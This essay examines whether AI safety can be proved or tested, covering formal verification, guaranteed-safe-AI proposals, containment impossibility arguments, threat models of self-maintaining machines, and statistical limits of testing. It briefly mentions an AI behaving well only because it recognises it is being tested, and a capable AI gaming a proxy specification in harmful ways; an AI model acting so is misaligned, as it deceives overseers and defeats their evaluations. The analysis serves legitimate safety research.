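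The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an attack called rowhammer under the heading *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* Suppose somebody proves from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2. If the program rewrites cells 1 and 3 fast enough, the electrical disturbance can change cell 2 anyway. The proof is valid, but real transistors do not behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

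*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) replies that this argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists prove theorems about models of the world, and Newton's model was accurate enough to land people on the moon although it fails for electrons and black holes. Paulson also accepts that no model can be shown to be right for ever. So he and Fetzer agree that a proof about an abstract program does not guarantee what a physical computer will do. If they stopped using the word "verification", as Chalmers recommends, they could still ask whether computers running proved programs fail less often, and they would need observations to answer that.

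The observations Paulson reports favour verification. Researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a partly verified program that translates code into machine instructions, found them in the parts that nobody had verified. He also asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what is left to test in seL4, a fully verified kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). Klein's list included:

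- code whose correctness the proof assumes
- versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover
- whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended
- speed and timing
- how the kernel works together with other software

The proof establishes, given its assumptions, that the verified code meets its specification for every possible input, so nobody needs to test for that. Testing could not cover every input. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A test driver could drive for years without that happening, but a proof would have to cover that case.

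### A cart that always stops

Suppose the hospital buys a driverless cart to carry medicines between its buildings. An AI system steers it, but a small separate controller can apply the brakes whatever the AI does. The specification says that the cart must never hit anything. The engineers assume the following:

1. The cart never goes faster than 6 metres per second.
2. The brakes start to work within half a second of the controller's command.
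3. They then reduce the speed by at least 4 metres per second every second.
4. Obstacles stand still, and the sensor detects each one before it is closer than 8 metres.

The controller brakes fully when the nearest obstacle is 8 metres away. The proof that the cart always stops in time is short.

1. Before the brakes start to work, the cart travels at most 6 × 0.5 = 3 metres.
2. A vehicle that moves at speed *v* and slows at rate *a* stops after *v*²/2*a* metres. Here that is at most 36/8 = 4.5 metres.
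3. So the cart stops within 7.5 metres, and at least half a metre of space remains.

This proof establishes only that the cart stops in time if the four assumptions hold, so no accident could refute it. Any of the assumptions could be false on a particular day. In each row of this table, exactly one assumption is false.

| What happens | Metres needed to stop | Metres available |
|---|---|---|
| The cart rolls downhill at 8 metres per second | 12 | 8 |
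| A worn part delays the brakes by a full second | 10.5 | 8 |
| Wet leaves halve the braking to 2 metres per second every second | 12 | 8 |
| A nurse steps out from behind a van, 5 metres ahead | 7.5 | 5 |

On the wet leaves, the cart hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second, the speed of a fast jog. The proof is still deductively valid, as was Hitchcock's argument about flying pigs. An engineer who rechecked the proof after the accident would find no error in its reasoning, and should check its assumptions about the ground instead.

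The engineers could choose more cautious assumptions, such as allowing for ice. On ice, the cart might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 21 metres to stop from full speed and would brake for almost everything in the yard. The engineers could instead keep the 8 metres and limit the cart to 3.5 metres per second. Either way, the proof would cover worse weather, but the medicines would arrive later. The specification doesn't require the cart to deliver anything, so even a cart that never moved would meet it.

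### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should argue for their safety in this way. It argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that none are left, and that an AI might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The proposal has three components, and the cart has a simple version of each.

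**The world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the cart, it consists of the four assumptions and some physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still.

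People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, so that nobody has to predict which one will happen. The cart's engineers could replace the assumption "obstacles stand still" with "people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second". The cart needs 2 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it could cover 4 metres, so the controller must brake at 11.5 metres instead of 7.5. The proof still wouldn't cover anyone moving faster than 2 metres per second, such as a running child.

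**The safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Once people can move, the cart's specification should instead say that the cart must not be moving when it touches anyone, because no controller can stop somebody from walking into a parked cart. Specifications for general-purpose systems are much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI that tries to score well on the substitute may find harmful ways to do so.

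**The verifier** produces the guarantee, which can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow some weaker results, such as an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing time. They rank ordinary testing near the bottom of their scale and a proof short enough for people to read and check at the top.

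Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the cart brakes for an obstacle 20,000 times a year. If the assumptions fail at most once in 100,000 stops, the formula gives at least an 82% chance of a year without a collision. If they fail at most once in a million stops, it gives at least 98%. The proof is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the failure rate, which somebody has to estimate by observing carts, brakes and weather.

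Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong. But moving the problem can be useful. The hospital started with a vague worry about a cart, and after the proof it has four assumptions that a mechanic can check. The cart can check some of them itself. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that switch to a backup when an assumption stops holding, so a cart that detected its wheels slipping could slow to walking pace.

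A more radical objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens accordingly. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

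The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest of these. An attacker needs to understand only the part of the world that their plan relies on, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan that might work. An AI might also have an accurate model that no human could audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and understandability in models of human behaviour. The point about stating beliefs openly is strong. It shows that critics of world models make assumptions too, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down good enough assumptions about, say, a chatbot with millions of users.

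### Impossible by the laws of physics

By "provable" Tegmark means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, even for a superintelligent machine, which is a stricter standard than persuading a judge. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes how this might work. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would check the proof and would not run any program without one. Likewise, a DNA synthesis machine or a drone would not operate without a proof that the action was safe. The rules would not depend on fear of a court, because breaking them would be physically impossible.

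"Provable" in this sense means that a harm is physically impossible, whereas the word ordinarily means that a claim can be supported by a proof. A locked steel door can stop a burglar whether or not anyone has proved that it will. To know that a harm is physically impossible, people still need an argument from the laws of physics and a description of the device, and the description can be wrong. For example, the laws of physics always permitted rowhammer, even when descriptions of memory chips left it out.

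Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will soon have formal guarantees about the physical world. His first example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, on which engineers used formal verification. Their guarantee covered errors in the code, but not a defective transistor or the descent itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

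Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body it described. When scientists mapped a millionth of one human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, since millions of hours of expert work have not.

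A commenter objected that Dickson had chosen an impossible task that nobody needs to carry out. A DNA machine could be set up to reject orders for certain known pathogens, and checking an order against a list requires no simulated bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest this, but they also propose verifying that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, so Dickson did not invent the harder task. Checking a list is much more practical but proves less, because the board of a DNA company would still need the bridge premise that every dangerous sequence is on the list.

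Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret extra circuit, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need constant, intrusive inspections. This seems to restate Fetzer's objection, but it adds the practical difficulty that AI companies may refuse the inspections.

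Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they do not have to verify whatever systems already exist. For the same reason, the theorem that no method can verify every possible program does not rule out verifying systems designed for it. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models built on them. Others in the discussion doubted that this helps much, because knowing the basic laws does not enable anyone to calculate what a large system will do. Engineers usually rely on measurements and generous safety margins instead.

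Omohundro's more modest aim is easier to defend. He said he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example with software that has no security holes. An untrusted AI could propose a design along with a proof that the design meets a specification, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anybody used the design. Another commenter thought such proofs were achievable but pointed out that it is much harder to prove that a program does no harm elsewhere. Engineers might prove that nobody can open the hospital's database without a password. But to prove that the medicine agent will never send a message that triggers an unknown fault in another hospital's computer, they would first have to describe every computer the agent might contact.

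### Cars that do not cause crashes

David Manheim, whose essay on the metal rod criticised companies for vague safety claims, thinks critics of formal proof give it too little credit. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* describes how engineers could build a provably safe self-driving car, leaving aside powerful AI in general. They would start with a verified kernel like seL4 and measure how often the car's sensors fail. As in the hospital's cart, a neural network could do the driving, but a simple verified program would block any action that broke formal driving rules.

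The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model developed by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye, a driving-technology company. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) later formalised RSS and proved its safety. RSS specifies what a car must do so that any crash is somebody else's fault. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because no rules for one car could guarantee that while other people drive badly.

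One commenter called Manheim's description a "total misrepresentation" of what RSS can do, because the road might be more slippery than the software estimates, the software might misread its layout, or pedestrians might not behave as the model assumes. Manheim answered that engineers already deal with brakes and slippery roads through ordinary safety analysis, and he added exceptions to his essay for meteors and for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car.

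The computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote to Manheim that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can reliably recognise every situation that is new to it. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and used it in his title.

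With this wording the two men disagree about very little, but the specification itself is still open to question. "Does not cause crashes" is a sensible requirement for a driver, but a passenger wants to know how likely she is to be hurt, whoever is to blame. A car could obey every rule and still be in many crashes, perhaps because it brakes in ways that other drivers do not expect. To support a claim about injuries, the manufacturer would need evidence from real roads as well as the proof about blame.

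### Proofs written by AI

For decades, a good reason not to attempt verification was that specialists had to write most of the proofs by hand. AI has begun to change this. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported results on what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it is correct. The AI systems succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

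A success rate of 27% does little harm here, because the checker rejects any faulty proof the AI produces and only computing time is lost. An error in the specification is more serious, because the checker will accept a valid proof that the program does the wrong thing. The vericoding problems came with specifications, so the results provide little evidence about how well anyone can write a specification for a system that deals with people.

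Tegmark hopes to avoid deploying the most powerful neural networks. Instead, developers would use them to discover a method, then have them write it out as ordinary code with a proof. In an early demonstration he described in 2023, his group trained a small network to add binary numbers. They automatically extracted its method as a Python program and proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training. He calls it a toy example. Addition is unusually easy to specify, and nobody has a similar definition of a good medical diagnosis.

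The British government's research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when he wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, has made a larger bet on the idea with a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) sets out the beliefs behind the programme. One is that testing will not be reliable enough to certify AI systems that can exploit situations no human has foreseen. Another is that people will eventually be able to build human-auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. This is a forecast about science, and far more ambitious than the forecast that AI will write good proofs. Faster theorem provers would make proofs based on such a model easier to produce, but they would not show that the model was accurate.

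### Is proof necessary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that they are demanding an impossible proof of safety, an accusation often made against people who warn about advanced AI. On the book's website, they say that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and might not be worth pursuing anyway. They accept that society should take justified risks, but they think the present danger is extreme enough to justify wanting to stop without such a proof, as it would be in a car heading for a cliff.

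The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two meanings of "we need proof-level guarantees." The normative claim is that building powerful AI without such guarantees would be irresponsible because so much is at stake. The empirical claim is that building it without them would almost inevitably lead to catastrophe. Shah was unsure about the normative claim, since delay also has downsides, and he disagreed with the empirical one.

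Someone can hold either view without the other. A cautious person might think that an unproved system would probably be harmless and still refuse to take the chance. Tegmark argues for such a rule, saying that AGI should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as new drugs are. Tegmark and Omohundro also come close to the empirical claim, since they expect malicious AGIs to find and exploit weaknesses in any system without a proof of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster too, but they attribute it to how little anyone understands about building such a machine, not to the lack of a proof.

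Evidence can support or weaken the empirical claim. Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, which would give people time to find the cause and fix it. One of his opponents in the discussion thought very capable systems would fail in ways that weaker systems never do, and so trusted mathematical analysis more than trial and error. Neither thought anyone could simply prove the sentence "This AI will be beneficial".

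Another participant explained why even that proof would not settle the matter. Somebody would first have to define "beneficial" formally, and the only way to check that definition would be for many competent people to look for flaws and find none. They could look for flaws in the AI itself instead. The definition would be much smaller than the AI, leaving less to check, but finding the proof could take enormous effort, and developers might have to build a less capable AI to make a proof possible.

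## Can it be proved that safe AI is impossible?

Some writers try to prove that nobody can make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. The best-known arguments start from a theorem about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. This one obviously finishes:

1. Print "I am not dangerous".
2. Stop.

If line 2 were "Go back to line 1", the program would obviously run for ever. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Since 1742 mathematicians have been trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). A program could test these even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. To know whether it ever stops, we would have to know whether the conjecture is true.

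The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. Turing showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs for ever" and runs for ever if the answer is "stops". The procedure would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

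In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which can be answered by counting them.

### From halting to harm

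*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Its main proof turns a question about harm into a question about halting.

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm takes any program and any input, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I without any contact with the outside world. It then does something certain to harm a person, such as giving a patient a fatal dose of morphine.
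3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to give the morphine. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
4. So anyone who asks Harm about HaltHarm learns whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The proof is correct. Taking T to be the program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture shows why Harm would have to be extraordinarily powerful.

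Alfonseca and colleagues get from all programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that nobody can contain it. By their definition, people can contain a machine only if they have a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard that blocked every action would prevent all harm but would not count as containment by this definition. The same is true of a guard that blocked every action it could not prove harmless, because it would sometimes block a harmless one.

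Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in an earlier preprint with the same title. In the 2021 version, they call "total containment" impossible, which is more accurate. They also accept that people might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. If the guard is cautious enough, all of the remaining errors could be needless refusals.

### All programs and one program

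The two-line program above shows that undecidability does not prevent people from proving things about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge University research centre CSER, compares this to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. Finding them is an undecidable problem. In 2021 there were still about 40 programs with five internal states that experts believed would never stop, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

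None of this guarantees that a proof exists for a given AI. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, including some that a particular program will never do a certain thing. Even if a proof exists, it may be far too long for anyone to find. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that particular programs can be verified. They answer that verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people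 are unpredictable in principle. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable.

Engineers could also restrict the machine's actions rather than the programs it can run. If the hospital's drug cabinet physically cannot release a fatal dose, HaltHarm gives nobody a fatal dose from it, whatever T does. The designers would have to find every other harmful action too, which gets harder as the machine can do more. Whether a superintelligence could be useful under such restrictions is an engineering question that Turing's theorem does not settle.

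### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI only from parts that always stop. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all. This is impractical even for short messages. A 38-character message has about 300 bits, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

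The limit on the input is essential, although the paper's title mentions only halting. For example, a program could take one even number above 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and order a fatal dose if it is not. This program halts on every input, but if the number has no size limit, proving that the program never orders a fatal dose would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

Melo and colleagues also describe a more practical method. After the network stops, a second program checks its output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless output, so nobody has to check all the inputs in advance. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing this second program, which is the problem of specification again.

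An AI agent runs its model in a loop, so the agent may never stop even if each run of the model does. A counter can force the agent to stop after a set number of steps. But an agent that always stops within a minute could still order a fatal dose in the first second. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting only makes an AI possible to check in principle, and does not make it safe.

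In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this only moves the difficulty. He grants that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system. But he argues that no procedure can establish safety across all possible finite systems, or decide for every self-modifying system whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety unless the system has stopped changing what it does.

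That conclusion is too strong, because a theorem about all self-modifying systems again does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Suppose the hospital agent rewrites its messages to the pharmacists every night, but a filter it cannot alter blocks any dose above the maximum. One proof about the filter then rules out overdoses by every future version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that this agent is not an AGI, since he treats unrestricted self-modification as part of being general. But then his claim that nobody can certify an AGI is partly true by definition. We can instead drop the term "AGI" and ask whether anyone needs a machine that can rewrite its own safety filter.

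### Yampolskiy's challenge

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On Controllability of AI* (2020), maintains that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved. This is the problem of how people could keep an AI more capable than themselves acting in their interests.

This claim is about what people know so far, so it needs no impossibility theorem, and one convincing solution would refute it. It does not imply that a solution is impossible. Before 1903 nobody had shown that an aeroplane could carry a pilot under its own power, yet it was possible. The claim better supports an argument about the burden of proof, that anyone who wants to build such an AI should first show that people can control it. Alfonseca and colleagues report that Yampolskiy had earlier gone further and advised never letting an AI out of confinement.

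### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that AGI would eventually kill everyone, whatever its makers intended. Remmelt Ellen has restated the argument for AI safety researchers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Once machines can do every job needed to maintain themselves, they no longer depend on human workers.
2. The machines' parts and designs vary. Variants whose effects help them to last and multiply become more common, even if no machine plans this.
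3. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and chips run best when very cold.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of the machines' effects to stop a drift towards those conditions.
5. So the environment eventually becomes lethal to humans.

One critic pointed out that failures in chip factories don't build up until everyone is dead, because people notice and correct them. Ellen replied that today's factories need living workers and a working human economy, which limits how dangerous they can become, and that self-sufficient machines would have no such limit. This is a good answer about factories, but it shows only that one safeguard would disappear, while Step 4 requires all the others to fail as well.

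Another critic gave the example of India's Hindu majority, which has refused to eat cows for generations despite the temptation. He thought a superhuman AI might resist temptation so reliably that nobody would expect a failure even over geological time. Ellen objected that such comparisons leave out essential parts of the argument. But step 4 depends on whether harmful variants spread faster than controls remove them, and nobody can know that without figures for both rates.

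The second critic concluded that the argument shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that a solution is logically impossible. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He is right that a ban can be justified without a logical impossibility, but a claim of practical impossibility also needs evidence.

### What counts as a proof here?

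The critic who mentioned the chip factories also objected to the word "proof". He said Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics uses "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in non-standard senses, and that anyone who claims a result has to communicate it clearly and in a standard way. Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, only that Landry had reasoned in a formal analytic notation. He had switched to the phrase "formal reasoning", but he added that proofs also exist outside mathematical notation, for example in software verification.

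Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". Without using it, both men could still ask whether other people can check every step from the premises to the conclusion. Software verification meets this standard because a short program can check the steps. Ellen translates Landry's reasoning because, he concedes, AI safety researchers could not feasibly check it in its original notation. Until they can, the original gives them no more reason to believe the conclusion than the plain version does. Even a fully checked derivation would depend on premises such as step 4.

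Ellen also said that Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written about confining AI, was working with Landry on a mathematical model of how thoroughly lethal sequences of machine actions are mixed in with harmless ones. Just as the smallest change to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint), a tiny change might make a harmless sequence lethal. If so, a control system simpler than the machines could not tell the two kinds of sequence apart. No finished paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The critic expected a respectable result, perhaps something like Rice's theorem, but with premises too strong for it to matter much for real AI.

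### Which kind of safety is impossible?

"Safe AI is impossible" may be true under one definition of "safe" and false under another. People may choose any definition if they keep to it. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, every system would pass a criterion that changed to match whatever the system did.

Suppose "safe" means that a system never harms anyone, however long it runs. No procedure can identify every program that meets this definition, though people can prove that some programs do. Physical machines fail it for a simpler reason, since even a small yearly risk makes harm almost certain eventually. If a kettle has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding somebody each year, the chance of ten million years without an injury is about 0.005%. So proving that no AI is safe in this sense does not show that AI is worse than a kettle. Landry's argument would show much more if its premises were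 true. Under this definition, it does not matter how slow the drift is.

Now suppose "safe" means that the chance of serious harm stays below 1% in every year. Still, no procedure can sort all programs correctly, but the hospital only needs to estimate the risk from one agent, and it can look for evidence about that agent. Landry's argument still applies to self-sufficient machines, because the limit covers every future year and a risk that kept growing would eventually exceed it.

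If the limit has to hold for only ten years, the halting argument no longer works. One can find out whether T stops within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. This might take far too long, and the outside world would still be hard to model, but neither difficulty comes from Turing's theorem. Landry's argument now depends on how fast the drift is. If the yearly chance of disaster started at 0.01% and doubled every ten years, it would reach only 0.02% after ten years, but about 10% after a century. Ellen describes the rate as unknown, so the argument can't establish whether the limit would hold for the first ten years.

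Yampolskiy's challenge is still serious under this easier definition. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would stay below a 1% yearly risk for even ten years, and a developer who wanted to build one would need evidence about that particular system.

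## How much can testing establish?

Most evidence about a particular AI system comes from running it many times and counting the failures. In the hospital example, the vendor ran version 4 of the agent on test set T, and it got all 1,000 medicine orders right. If we assume, generously, that those orders were a fair sample of the ones the hospital's doctors place, the board can calculate how high the agent's failure rate might still be.

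### The rule of three

Assume that the agent gets each order wrong with the same probability *p*, and that its errors are independent.

1. The chance that it gets *n* orders in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. A board that works at 95% confidence dismisses any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot dismiss is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
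3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 orders without an error, the agent could still be getting 3 in every 1,000 wrong, or 600 a year at a hospital that handles 200,000 orders annually. The same equation gives the number of error-free trials a board needs before it can claim a particular error rate.

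| Claimed failure rate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The hospital would need 15 years of orders without an error to support, at 95% confidence, an error rate of at most one in a million. Someone would also have to work out the right answer to each order, which would take a pharmacist about 25 years of full-time work at one minute per order.

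One error in the run raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the board needs over 50% more trials. If the engineers fix the error and continue the count, the later trials test a different agent from the earlier ones.

The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the limit, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the board had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

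### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software has to fail far less often than one time in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

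Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models. In this approach, engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug, repeat, and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely by then that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

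Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test. If a system gets one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 16 months of testing for the same reliability. They add that checking whether each answer is right often takes much longer than running the test, a problem the hospital also has.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, repeat a rule of thumb from this line of work: if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible initially. After *t* hours without failure, the chance of *s* more is then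 *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. After one year without failure, the chance of ten more is 1 in 11.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliners fly safely because nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015.

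The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Such a test would also show only that the cars are about as safe as people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20% safer than people, their makers would need to test them for 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence.

The number of miles depends on which harm the makers count and how sure they want to be. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the requirement for deaths would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, although the cars would be no safer.

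### What people believed before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objected that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. He and his colleagues preferred to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much a perfect test score should raise confidence in the hospital agent. Suppose the agent is either sound, and never makes a mistake, or flawed, and gets one order in 1,000 wrong on average. A sound agent is certain to get all 1,000 test orders right, and a flawed one has a 37% chance of doing so. The perfect score therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by 1/0.37, or about 2.7. This multiplier is the same for all three board members, although they started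 with different opinions.

| Probability that the agent is sound, before the test | After 1,000 clean orders | Clean orders needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | about 5,900 |
| 50% | 73% | about 2,900 |
| 95% | 98% | none |

All three saw the same test and reasoned correctly from it. The member who ends at 98% got nearly all of her confidence from her starting opinion, or prior, so the others should ask her what supports it. She might have watched the engineers review the design, or she might just like the vendor. They should also ask what kind of flaw she had in mind, because if a flawed agent erred only once in 100,000 orders, the perfect score would multiply the odds that the agent is sound by just 1.01.

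Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers have examined a system closely enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, then *n* hours without failure give good grounds to expect another 10*n*. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes no more about the engineers' prior beliefs than the engineers can justify. An aircraft maker can therefore extend its claims gradually. A new model with few planes in service might need to run for 100,000 hours without failure in its first year. Testing it for 10,000 hours without failure would support that claim, and each year without failure would then support the claim for the next.

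This is a good argument for aircraft, but it depends on the 95% prior, which comes from engineers who understand the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that level of understanding infeasible for systems based on machine learning, because training produces their inner workings, which nobody can read the way engineers read a design. A language model developer who wants the tenfold bonus needs other support for the prior. A high score on the same tests cannot provide it, because that would count the evidence twice.

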